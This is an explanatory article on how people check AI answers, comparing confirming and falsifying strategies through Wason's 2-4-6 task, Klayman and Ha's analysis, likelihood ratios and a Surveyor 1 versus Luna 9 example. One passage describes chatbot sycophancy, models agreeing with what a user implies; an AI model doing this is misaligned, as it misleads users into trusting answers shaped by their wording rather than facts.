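# Confirming or trying to falsify: how people check AI answers

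## Two ways to check an answer

Checking an AI answer means treating it as a hypothesis and looking outside the answer for evidence of whether it is right. Someone with a confirming strategy chooses checks that could support the answer, while someone with a falsifying strategy chooses checks that the answer would fail if it were wrong. Research on this choice comes partly from the psychology of hypothesis testing, which goes back to the 1960s, and partly from much newer experiments on people who use chatbots and AI search.

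Suppose a user asks a chatbot which spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, meaning a landing gentle enough for the equipment to keep working. The chatbot replies: "Surveyor 1 made the first soft landing on the Moon. NASA launched it on 30 May 1966, and it touched down on 2 June in Oceanus Procellarum, a large lava plain. It sent more than 11,000 pictures back to Earth." (The reply is invented, but the spacecraft and the numbers are real.) Of its five claims, the launch date, landing date, landing site and number of pictures are correct. The claim that Surveyor 1 was first, which is the only thing the user wanted to know, is false.

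Two people check this reply. Ruth looks for facts that support it. She opens the University of Arizona's *Surveyor I* page and finds the launch on 30 May, the landing on 2 June in Oceanus Procellarum, and the count of 11,240 pictures. All four details match the reply, so she accepts it.

Owen starts by assuming that the answer is wrong and asking which claim would then be false. The launch date could be accurate even if Surveyor 1 came second. If the answer is wrong, some other craft landed before 2 June 1966, so he searches for earlier landings. He needs only one page, the European Space Agency's calendar entry *3 February*, which records that the Soviet craft Luna 9 made the first soft landing on any celestial body on 3 February 1966. Surveyor 1 landed four months later and was the first American craft to make a soft landing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From the Archives* (2019).

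Ruth did more work than Owen, but all four of her checks would have come out the same way whether or not Surveyor 1 was first. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson explains this problem in his 1998 review, *Confirmation Bias*, using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. The ratio for Ruth's launch date is close to 1, so the match is almost no evidence that the answer is right, though it may count slightly because a chatbot that got the date wrong would look less reliable on everything else. Owen's search is a discriminating check, one that a right answer usually passes and a wrong one usually fails. Nickerson reports that people often consider only how well a result fits their hypothesis, and not how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false.

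### A positive test can still expose an error

The kind of test a person runs is separate from the result they hope for, a distinction Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha drew in a paper that later work relies on heavily. A positive test examines a case that should come out "yes" if the hypothesis is true, and a negative test examines a case that should come out "no". Neither definition depends on what the tester hopes for or how likely the test is to reveal a mistake, so looking for a "yes" doesn't by itself show that Ruth went wrong.

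Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, considered rules that sort many cases, such as a theory about which kinds of stars have planets. An astronomer with such a theory can run a positive test by pointing a telescope at a star that should have planets. If the star has none, the theory is wrong. For a single factual answer like the chatbot's, the cases are the statements that should be true, or should be false, if the answer is right. Here are four for the Surveyor answer.

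| Question the checker looks up | Result if the answer is right | Actual result | Kind of test | Error exposed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did Surveyor 1 land on 2 June 1966? | Yes | Yes | Positive | No |
| Does Surveyor 1 come first in a dated list of soft landings? | Yes | No | Positive | Yes |
| Did any craft land softly before 2 June 1966? | No | Yes | Negative | Yes |
| Did Apollo 11 make the first soft landing? | No | No | Negative | No |

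The second row is a positive test that refutes the answer, and the fourth is a negative test that had little chance of refuting it. As Klayman and Ha point out, "seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean either testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no" or testing cases where the hypothesis is most likely to fail. Philosophers of science who urged researchers to try to falsify their theories meant the second, but psychologists' experiments had mostly measured the first.

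The positive test strategy is the habit of running mostly positive tests of the hypothesis one has in mind. Ruth has this habit, but she could have kept it and still found the mistake if she had picked the question in the second row. Her confirming strategy was to choose details because they would support the answer, and this led her to questions that could not have exposed the mistake.

### Search, reading and memory

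Confirmation bias is broader than either strategy. It means favouring what one already believes when seeking, reading or remembering evidence. Nickerson reserves the term for selectivity that people are mostly unaware of, so it does not cover a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only the evidence that helps the client.

Ruth's case shows how the bias could enter at each stage. Her search was lopsided because she looked only for details from the reply. Her reading may have been lopsided too. The Arizona page she used to confirm the dates calls Surveyor 1 the first *U.S.* spacecraft to land softly, and she missed the qualifier. If she had also come across a page about Luna 9, a month later she might remember only the page that agreed with the chatbot.

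Testing the decisive claim itself would not necessarily have helped her. A search for "Surveyor 1 first soft landing" can turn up a NASA page that lists "First soft-landing on the Moon" among Surveyor 1's achievements. The page calls it a true soft-lander, unlike the Soviet Luna craft, presumably because Luna 9 ejected a capsule that rolled upright. But NASA's *Luna 9* credits the Soviet probe with the first soft landing, as does ESA. A checker who stops at the first page that supports the claim will miss this conflict.

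Two groups of psychologists have measured confirmation bias at all three stages: searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it. Teovanović and Berthet, in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, gave 200 people in France nine tasks. In some, participants chose which information they would want to test a hypothesis; in others, they judged which evidence was informative or picked out which evidence they had seen before. Participants chose confirming options 69% of the time and disconfirming options 48% of the time. The gap was largest in search, at 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in memory and 0.31 in weighing evidence. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the researchers adapted search tasks to measure the other two stages. The people most biased at one stage were not reliably the most biased at the others, so Teovanović and Berthet treat the three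 as related but separate tendencies.

Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and memory recall*, used four controversial topics on which their 199 participants already had opinions. Again, the bias was strongest in search. In interpretation it appeared only for the more polarizing topics, and in memory they found none. The two studies differ on memory, perhaps because recognising evidence from an abstract puzzle is unlike recalling arguments about a political question. The shared finding about search matters most for checking AI answers, because Ruth could read every page she opens fairly and still be wrong if her search favoured one answer.

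### What is different about an AI answer

In the classic experiments, people tested their own guesses. A user who asks a chatbot about lunar landings usually has no guess and adopts the chatbot's. Nickerson's review finds that people favour confirming evidence even for hypotheses in which they have no personal stake. There is also anchoring, in which the first value or answer people see influences their later judgement. Ruth, for example, had read "Surveyor 1" before she thought of any other candidate.

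Sometimes the user already has a belief, and confirmation bias can then work against the AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, treats the AI's advice as outside evidence that people have to fit to an assumption they have already made. It cites an experiment in which people bet on their own judgements, and a partner's agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. Nickerson points out that someone who sets out to refute another person's claim can also be showing confirmation bias, in favour of their own belief that the claim is false. So a user who distrusts chatbots and looks for mistakes is not necessarily a careful checker.

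The AI's answer also comes in fluent prose, often with reasons and links. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, notes that search companies increasingly add both, and that explanations and links can help people avoid accepting wrong answers, although few people inspect the sources. Links can also mislead those who do. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by the Miami Herald, gives an example from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the system answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three linked pages, a Wikipedia article, gave both years, so a reader who followed the link looking for "1987" would have found it.

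A chatbot can also write new support on request. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) stresses that a search engine, by contrast, selects from existing pages. Models tend to agree with what the user says or implies, which is known as sycophancy. If Ruth had gone back to the chatbot and asked "So Surveyor 1 really was the first?", a "yes" might have reflected her wording more than the facts.

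Finally, AI answers are usually right, at least on questions like this one. At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google Search and found that AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. These percentages also measure only whether the overview answered the question correctly. Oumi found that the cited pages backed only 67% of all claims in the overviews, and that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully backed by their sources. Still, a user who accepted every overview without checking would have had the right answer about nine times in ten. Such a user gets little practice at finding errors, and a check that always confirms the answer will seem to work.

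Models vary a great deal in what they do when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to reward models for recalling facts correctly and for declining when they cannot. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 55%.

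Read quickly, 59% sounds like the share of all answers that are wrong, which it is not. The firm's methodology page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out questions that the model answers correctly. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines or gives a partly correct answer on the remaining 16. At 4%, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same page, it would give only one or two wrong answers. The questions are hard, so these figures don't carry over to everyday use. They do show that when some of the strongest models lack the knowledge to answer a question, they give an ordinary-looking answer more often than they decline to answer.

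### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

Research on people and AI calls Ruth's mistake overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. Underreliance means rejecting a right one. For example, a user might get the correct answer, "Luna 9", from the chatbot but reject it after looking at NASA's list of Surveyor 1's firsts. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

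These definitions describe the outcome, not how the person reached it. Someone who accepts a right answer without looking at the evidence has relied on it appropriately. If a system is right 91% of the time, a person who accepts everything relies appropriately on 91% of its answers and overrelies on the rest. Experimenters studying how people check answers therefore have to include enough wrong ones, and have to count wrong answers accepted separately from right answers rejected. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance, but may also lead them to reject many right answers.

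The first question is whether people mostly check like Ruth or like Owen. Psychologists have argued over a version of it since Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which people had to discover a rule about numbers. The same question now arises when people check AI answers with web searches, ask a chatbot follow-up questions, or test AI-written software. If most people look for a "yes", we also need to know when that hides an error from them and when it leads them to one. Other questions are whether seeing the AI's answer first changes what people look for, and whether an observer can tell a person's strategy from their searches and clicks alone. People might be led to look for errors by an instruction, a display of the case against the answer, or a forcing function. A forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think before going on, such as requiring them to enter their own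 answer before they see the AI's. Any of these might also just teach people to reject more answers, including right ones.

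## The positive test strategy

Much of what psychologists know about how people test ideas comes from a number game that Peter Wason devised at University College London. Like Ruth and Owen, the players had to choose which cases to look at before deciding that an idea was right.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. Each student learned that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule the experimenter had in mind. The rule concerned the relation between the three numbers, so it wasn't something like "all numbers above 50". The game then went like this:

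1. The student wrote down three numbers (a "triple") and the reason for choosing them.
2. The experimenter said whether the triple fitted the rule.
3. The student went on proposing triples until they felt highly confident, and then announced a rule.
4. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student carried on. The session ended when the student found the rule, gave up or had spent 45 minutes on it.

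The true rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". So 1-2-3 fits, and so does 5-90-1000, but 6-4-2 doesn't.

One first-year student, a woman of 19, proposed 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and was told each time that the triple fitted. She announced that you start with any number and add two each time, which was wrong. She tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. After 3-10-17 and 0-3-6 she announced that the gap between neighbouring numbers is always the same, which is nearly the same as her previous wrong rule. She then tried 12-8-4, got her first "no", and announced a fourth wrong rule, that you add the same number each time. She tried a triple with uneven gaps, 1-4-9, only after that, and got the answer after 17 minutes in total.

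Six of the 29 students (21%) got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The successful six proposed an average of eight triples before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who got it wrong. The triples also differed in content, with 15 of the 22 never proposing one that conflicted with a reason they had already written down. After students were told their rule was wrong, the next triple they proposed still fitted that rule in just over half of the cases.

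Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when the situation doesn't look scientific. He thought most of the students collected confirming cases and took them as proof, when they should have tried to eliminate their rule. He considered whether students had announced a rule just to get out of the room, but they seemed keen, and surprised to be wrong. They might also have been used to number puzzles with one correct continuation. That could explain a first mistake, but not why nine students announced two or more wrong rules, since after the first they knew that more than one rule fitted 2-4-6.

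Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten found the right one at their next attempt and the other three made no further announcement. The experimenter had told them their rule was wrong, so they knew to look for another. Wason remarks that in real life no authority judges our inferences. Ruth was in that position when she accepted the Surveyor answer, because nobody told her to try again.

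The starting example also caused some of the failures. The triple 2-4-6 is very regular, and people reasonably assume that the experimenter chose it for a reason. *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing* (Carruth, 2008) describes an experiment by Van der Henst and colleagues in which players got the impression that the first triple was random. Of these players, 55% found the rule, compared with 24% of players who saw the triple presented in the usual way. In another experiment, players who used dice to make their triples got the rule on their first guess 66% of the time. So Wason's 21% partly reflects how the task was presented, not only how well people test ideas.

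### When looking for a "yes" can refute

Klayman and Ha accepted that people mostly run positive tests, which later experiments had confirmed many times, but they disagreed with Wason about what this means. A student who thinks the rule is "going up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 expects a "yes", but a "no" would show that her rule is wrong. In Wason's game she never gets a "no", because every triple that goes up by two also fits his rule of increasing numbers.

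A hypothesis like hers can be wrong in two ways. It may cover a case that the true rule excludes, or leave out a case that the true rule includes. Testing a case the hypothesis covers can reveal only a wrong inclusion, and testing a case it excludes can reveal only a wrong omission. Whether there is an error to find depends on how the cases the hypothesis covers relate to the cases the true rule covers, and Klayman and Ha distinguish five possible relations. In the table, the player's hypothesis is always "going up by two", and only the true rule changes.

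| Relation | True rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis too narrow | Any increasing numbers | Never | Yes: 1-2-3 gets a "yes" |
| Hypothesis too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Never |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| Disjoint (no case in common) | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time: 6-8-10 gets a "no" | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |
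| Exactly right | Going up by two | Never | Never |

The top row shows Wason's game. A player could keep proposing triples like 6-8-10, 1-3-5 and 101-103-105 and get only "yes" answers. Klayman and Ha point out that Wason deliberately chose such a broad rule to show the danger of relying on confirming cases.

The reverse is true of the too-broad hypothesis. A player who takes the advice to disprove one's ideas to mean proposing triples that should fail would try 1-2-3, 5-9-30 and 6-4-2. All three would get a "no", as expected, and the player would become more sure of a wrong rule. Testing 1-3-5, which the player expects to fit, could reveal the mistake.

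The disjoint relation can't come up in Wason's game, because the starting triple fits both the player's guess and the true rule. It could come up only in a game that began with no example. When the hypothesis is exactly right, every test agrees with it, but this proves the hypothesis only if the number of cases is finite and the tester has checked them all.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, commercials will keep succeeding, and the manufacturer will correct its belief only by trying something else, such as magazine advertisements. If only prime-time commercials work, it will find out by running commercials at other hours and will learn nothing from trying radio. Klayman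 and Ha argue that positive testing is a sensible default, partly because under common conditions it is more likely than negative testing to refute the hypothesis.

The table covers only the kind of test that Wason's students could run, in which the tester uses the hypothesis to pick a case and then learns whether it fits the true rule. Sometimes a person can instead start with a case already known to have the property. For example, a researcher with a theory about the causes of schizophrenia can check whether the history of someone with a diagnosis matches the theory. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because the answer should be "yes" if the theory is right. But this kind of test can find wrong omissions and so show that a theory is too narrow, which the other kind of positive test cannot do, however many are run.

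People can even solve Wason's problem by positive testing if they have two hypotheses to test. Ryan Tweney and colleagues showed this in 1980 by changing the labels. Their experimenter answered "DAX" for an increasing triple and "MED" for any other, so players had two rules to discover. Players ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they tested both triples they expected to be DAX and triples they expected to be MED. A triple they expected to be MED was also one they expected not to be DAX, so each positive test of one rule was also a negative test of the other. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt report in *When Falsification Fails* that 60% of the players got the DAX rule right at their first announcement. In a more difficult version by Michael Gorman and colleagues, 88% of players with the two labels solved the problem, compared with 21% of those without them.

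### A simulated laboratory

A guessing game about numbers is very different from finding out how something works. To study something closer to that, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977), in *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, built a small artificial world on a computer screen. It contained triangles, squares and discs, some bright and some dim. Participants typed in an angle to fire a particle across the screen, and had to work out which objects stopped it when it came near them.

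In fact the dim objects did, whatever their shape. The researchers arranged the first two screens so that people would suspect the triangles instead, and about half of them did. The researchers dropped the others from this part of the analysis because the next step relied on the triangle hypothesis. That left 20 people, according to Carruth. Each of them looked at ten pairs of new screens and chose the one in each pair that would better test their idea. About 70% of their choices were screens that the researchers had classed as likely to confirm it, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had told some participants to confirm their hypothesis and others to disprove it, but this made no significant difference.

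Mynatt and colleagues interpreted the result as strong evidence of confirmation bias, because people passed over the screens where they could have tested another explanation.

But the triangle hypothesis and the truth overlapped, so firing at triangles could have refuted the hypothesis. A bright triangle would have let the particle through. The same study gives a reason to doubt that people wanted to avoid evidence against their ideas. When participants came across a result that plainly contradicted their hypothesis, they rejected the hypothesis.

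Kevin Dunbar's 1993 experiment, summarised by Garavan and colleagues, shows that a test meant to confirm a hypothesis can produce key evidence against it without leading people to abandon it. Twenty people tried to discover how certain genes are controlled, after training that led them to expect one gene to switch another on. The real mechanism was inhibition. The first results that didn't fit came from tests that people had designed to confirm the switching-on idea. Those who solved the problem made explaining these results their new goal. The others adjusted the old idea to fit them, and 13 of the 20 still held it at the end.

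Garavan and colleagues also describe a study by Kareev and Halberstadt, who asked people to rate how useful various triples would be to an imaginary player of the 2-4-6 game. People rated positive tests highest. But when they knew the true rule, and so knew how each test would turn out, they rated refutations as more useful than confirmations. People seem to value a refutation when they see one but have trouble predicting which tests will produce one.

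### Were the players reasoning sensibly?

In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, Farris and Revlin (1989) argued that researchers had misread what the players were doing. Suppose a player believes the rule is "even numbers". She tests this by assuming that the rule is instead, say, "odd numbers", and proposes 3-5-7. If the experimenter says "yes", the rule can't be "even numbers". If the experimenter says "no", "odd numbers" is ruled out and "even numbers" is still plausible. Farris and Revlin call this a counterfactual strategy. An experimenter who sees "odd numbers" written next to 3-5-7 will record that she was looking for confirmation, although she was testing "even numbers".

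In their experiments, undergraduates who only had to assess hypotheses consistently tried to disconfirm them. Students who also had to come up with the hypotheses used the counterfactual strategy. A third experiment suggested that the choice of strategy depended partly on the logic of the task and partly on which outcomes would be desirable.

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *Another look at eliminative and enumerative behaviour in a conceptual task*, compared the argument with Klayman and Ha's account and preferred an extended version of the counterfactual strategy, because it may resolve a paradox about why people succeed. But the argument does not easily explain the failures in Wason's original experiment. Wason compared each triple with all the reasons the student had written down so far, not just the latest. If a student wrote "even numbers" and later proposed 3-5-7 to see whether that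 was false, he would have counted 3-5-7 as a clashing triple. Fifteen of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule never proposed a clashing triple, though they could still have been trying to refute ideas they hadn't written down.

The counterfactual strategy can also be logically sound and still miss the mistake. The triple 3-5-7 refutes "even numbers", but it goes up by two, like 2-4-6. Similarly, the student who needed five announcements learned from 1-3-5 that the numbers didn't have to be even, then announced "add two" without having tried a different gap. Ruth's checks of the Surveyor answer had the same weakness.

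In Wason's selection task, people see four cards, E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the other side. Most choose E and 4, or only E, but they need E and 7. The rule can fail in only one way, when a vowel has an odd number behind it, whereas a guess in the 2-4-6 task can be too broad or too narrow.

### Five ways an AI answer can go right or wrong

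The five relations carry over most directly to AI answers that pick out a group of things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which Apollo missions landed people on the Moon. The true set is Apollo 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 17. These are five replies the chatbot could give:

- "Apollo 11, 12, 14 and 15" is too narrow. All four missions landed, so looking up the missions in the answer will never expose the error. The user has to look up one that isn't there, such as Apollo 16.
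- "Apollo 11 to 17" is too broad. Looking up Apollo 13 exposes the error, because that crew had to turn back without landing. Looking up the missions that the answer leaves out will never expose it.
- "Apollo 11 to 16" overlaps with the truth. It's what you get by counting six landings from Apollo 11 and forgetting that Apollo 13 failed. The user could catch it by looking up Apollo 13, which shouldn't be there, or Apollo 17, which should.
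- "Apollo 7, 8, 9 and 10" is disjoint from the truth. All four carried crews and none landed, so the first mission the user looks up will expose the error.
- "Apollo 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 17" is exactly right, and every check will agree with it. As only eleven Apollo missions carried crews, a patient user could look up all of them and be certain. Few questions have so short a list of candidates.

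If we treat the reply about Surveyor 1 as a set of claims, it is one of the overlapping cases, because it included a false claim and left out Luna 9. Either a positive or a negative question could therefore show that it was wrong.

The too-narrow answer is the one most likely to get past a user who checks conscientiously. The user looks up the four missions on the screen, finds that all four landed on the Moon, and has no reason to think of Apollo 16. Checking those four more carefully would give the same result. It would help to start from the Moon landings instead of the answer. A user who remembers that the geologist Harrison Schmitt walked on the Moon could look up his mission, Apollo 17, and notice that it isn't in the answer. A list of landings from a source other than the chatbot would also show what is missing.

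Looking up the missions in the too-broad answer can expose the error, but won't always. Six of the seven missions in "Apollo 11 to 17" landed, so a user who looks up only Apollo 11, 12 and 17 will accept the answer.

The right check also depends on which mistake would do more harm. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who mostly wants to avoid hiring someone incompetent should examine the people judged competent, while a doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease should re-examine people who tested negative. The same applies to checking a chatbot's answers. Someone who asks which mushrooms in a basket are safe to eat should check the ones the answer calls safe, since eating a poisonous mushroom could kill them, while leaving out a safe one would only make the meal smaller. Someone who asks which of their medicines are dangerous to take together should check the combinations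 the answer doesn't mention.

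## When a confirming check can expose a wrong answer

A user who looks up one mission from a chatbot's list might happen to pick the one that doesn't belong. Klayman and Ha worked out how likely a single test is to refute a wrong hypothesis, and when a positive test is more likely to do so than a negative one.

### The chance of a refutation

The chances that a single test refutes the hypothesis are

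z+ = P(not true | hypothesis says yes) for a positive test

z− = P(true | hypothesis says no) for a negative test

The answer "Apollo 11 to 16" to the question about Moon landings wrongly includes Apollo 13 and leaves out Apollo 17. Someone who looks up one of its six flights at random has a 1 in 6 chance of exposing an error. NASA flew 27 crewed missions in its Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes, so someone who looks up one of the 21 flights not in the answer at random has a 1 in 21 chance.

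The general result comes from the same counting. Suppose there are N cases, the hypothesis covers a share p of them, and the truth covers an equal share. Because the two sets are the same size, every wrong inclusion has a wrong omission to match it. If there are k of each, a positive test looks for k errors among pN cases, and a negative test looks for k errors among (1 − p)N cases. So

z+ / z− = (1 − p) / p

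and positive tests refute more often whenever p is below one half. In the Moon example they do so 3.5 times as often. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the factor is 99.

Which test works better also depends on the list of candidates. If the user considers only the eleven crewed Apollo missions, the answer covers more than half of them, and a negative test is slightly more likely to expose an error (1 in 5 against 1 in 6). Klayman and Ha think such cases are uncommon, because people usually try to explain the rarer property. If 80% of a population had some disease, for example, researchers would look for what makes the other 20% immune.

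The shares may also differ. If the truth covers a share t of the cases and the hypothesis a share h, then t = h(1 − z+) + (1 − h)z−, since every true case is either inside the hypothesis or outside it. Rearranging gives

z+ = 1 − t/h + z−(1 − h)/h

Positive tests are also the better choice when a hypothesis is broader than the truth but still covers less than half of the cases. When it is narrower than the truth, the better test depends on the particular errors. In Wason's game z+, the chance that a positive test exposes a wrong hypothesis, was zero. His rule of increasing numbers wasn't especially broad, since only about one in six triples drawn from a large range of numbers fits it, but "going up by two" covers far fewer.

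Omissions are hard to find by going through everything an answer leaves out. A user with an independent list of the six landings could check each one against the answer "Apollo 11 to 16". Each look-up would have a 1 in 6 chance of revealing the missing landing. Klayman and Ha show that, for rare properties, this method beats negative testing in general, as long as the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases.

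### Narrowing down many hypotheses

These calculations are for someone with one hypothesis who wants to know whether it is wrong. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, considered a learner who wants to find the right rule among many, as in the game of twenty questions. The learner proposes an item, hears whether it fits the true rule, and drops every rule that predicted otherwise. If there are N equally plausible rules and n of them predict a "yes", the uncertainty that the learner can expect to have left is

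[n ln n + (N − n) ln(N − n)] / N

If all the possible rules are equally likely, a check leaves the fewest rules on average when half of them cover the item tested. An item that only 1% of the rules cover will almost always get a "no", which eliminates only that 1%.

Navarro and Perfors call a rule sparse if it covers fewer than half of the possible items. If most rules are sparse, most items fit few of them, so a question about an arbitrary item will usually get an uninformative "no". A learner can ask a more informative question by choosing an item that fits a rule she already has in mind, which brings the share of rules predicting "yes" closer to half.

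"Near optimal" here means near the best that someone with a limited memory can do. A simulation in Perfors and Navarro (2009), *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, used 128 rules, each covering about 20% of the items, and a learner who could think about seven rules at a time. The ideal item to test is one that 64 rules cover, because either answer then eliminates half of them. About 24 of the 121 rules she isn't thinking about cover any given item. If all seven of her rules also cover it, as in a positive test, the total is about 31. If none do, as in a negative test, it stays at 24. Positive testing eliminated rules faster than negative testing, though choosing items that split the seven rules evenly was slightly better at finding the true rule within a given number of questions. A learner who could think about all 128 rules would halve them each time and finish in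 seven questions. So the case for positive testing weakens as fewer rules remain and the learner can keep them all in mind.

Sparsity must come from how people think, because logically every sparse rule has a broad opposite, such as "not prime" for "prime". Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and got 70 different rules, most of them sparse. Navarro and Perfors suggest that people prefer categories whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. The members of a small group, such as mother, father, daughter and son, can be very alike, while a group that includes most family relations is bound to be mixed.

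People seem to adjust how they check to the size of the hypothesis. In *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* (2016), Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors had people search for hidden ships in a game based on Battleship by asking for positive or negative evidence. People asked for less positive evidence as the hypotheses got larger, and asked for negative evidence more often when the hypotheses were large. But in an earlier paper, *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing* (2014), the same researchers noted that people who request specific instances favour positive ones and adapt less to how sparse the hypotheses are. Looking up one claim from a chatbot's reply is closer to requesting a specific instance.

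### What a passed check is worth

So far a single "no" has been enough to refute a hypothesis. Real checks are less reliable. Web pages contain mistakes, and a right answer can fail a check because the user misread something. Klayman and Ha point out that a refutation then counts only as evidence against the hypothesis, and that a confirmation counts as some evidence for it. How much either counts depends on the likelihood ratio:

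odds after the check = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an AI answers 400 questions and gets 300 right, so before any check the probability that an answer is right is 0.75. A weak check, such as matching a date in the reply to a web page, would pass 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, while a discriminating check would pass 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

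| Check | Right answers that pass (of 300) | Wrong answers that pass (of 100) | Probability right after a pass | Probability right after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 285 | 70 | 285/355 ≈ 0.80 | 15/45 ≈ 0.33 |
| Discriminating | 270 | 20 | 270/290 ≈ 0.93 | 30/110 ≈ 0.27 |

The weak check has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so a pass raises the probability that the answer is right only from 0.75 to about 0.80. The discriminating check has a ratio of 4.5, so a pass raises it to about 0.93. A failure lowers it to about 0.27, which is a reason to look further but doesn't prove the answer is wrong.

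The user's hopes don't affect these numbers. Someone who runs the discriminating check hoping for a "yes" will still see 80 of the 100 wrong answers fail, compared with only 30 for the weak check. Klayman and Ha make a similar point about interviews. In experiments by Mark Snyder and colleagues, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test for someone who suspects an introvert, but introverts and extroverts answer it differently. Later studies found that people usually choose questions that distinguish the two when they can, while still preferring ones where a "yes" fits their hypothesis.

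It takes five passes on weak checks to match one pass on a discriminating check. Each weak pass multiplies the odds by 1.36, so three passes raise them from 3 to about 7.5, a probability of about 0.88.

Even the 0.88 assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely, either among wrong answers or among right ones. Claims inside one AI answer seldom meet this condition. In the reply about Surveyor 1, the chatbot had accurate details about the wrong craft, so once one detail matched, the others were likely to match too. Suppose that 70% of wrong answers have every detail correct and the other 30% have every detail wrong. Each detail alone is still a check that 70% of wrong answers pass. But after the first pass, the other two checks can't expose a wrong answer, and if the details of right answers also match or fail together, three passes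 leave the probability at 0.80.

Looking up the details on different websites doesn't solve this, because the details would match on any accurate site.

### Asking about only one side

To judge how strongly a passed check supports an answer, the user needs to know how often right answers pass and how often wrong answers pass. Psychologists call it a pseudodiagnostic choice when someone asks only how well the evidence fits one hypothesis, the habit that Nickerson described.

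Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, tested this with psychology students, 167 of whom gave complete data. Each student imagined being an undersea explorer who had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, which had registered about the same number of pots. The student could make two phone calls, and each call revealed what percentage of one island's pots had one of the features. These were the figures in the first problem:

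| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who called Coral Island twice learned that most of its pots had wide mouths and most had curved handles, and might well conclude that the pot came from there. But both features were more common on Shell Island, which the student could have learned only by asking both islands about the same feature.

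The students solved four problems and learned the correct island after each. On the first problem, fewer than a quarter chose to compare the same feature for both islands. About half of the students also had to uncover a third figure each time, so they always saw one feature for both islands. By the fourth problem, 71% of this group chose to compare the same feature, versus 33% of the others. The biggest change came when students saw the comparison after learning that their own conclusion was wrong.

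Students who reached the correct island by luck learned the wrong lesson. In the group without the third figure, 41 students did so after choosing a worthless pair on the third problem, and all 41 chose a worthless pair again on the fourth. Correct answers encourage AI users to keep relying on a weak check in the same way. If an AI is right 75% of the time and someone accepts every answer that passes the weak check, about 80% of the answers they accept will be correct, mostly because the AI is usually right.

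People can use the comparison when they can see both figures. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which people had to tell apart two kinds of imaginary creature, Gloms and Fizos, and could see how common each feature was in both. They tended to ask about the features whose frequency differed most, such as wearing hula hoops (10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos). People did much worse when they had to ask for the second figure themselves. Of 65 advanced medical students who each diagnosed two fictitious cases, only 11 asked for the right figure both times.

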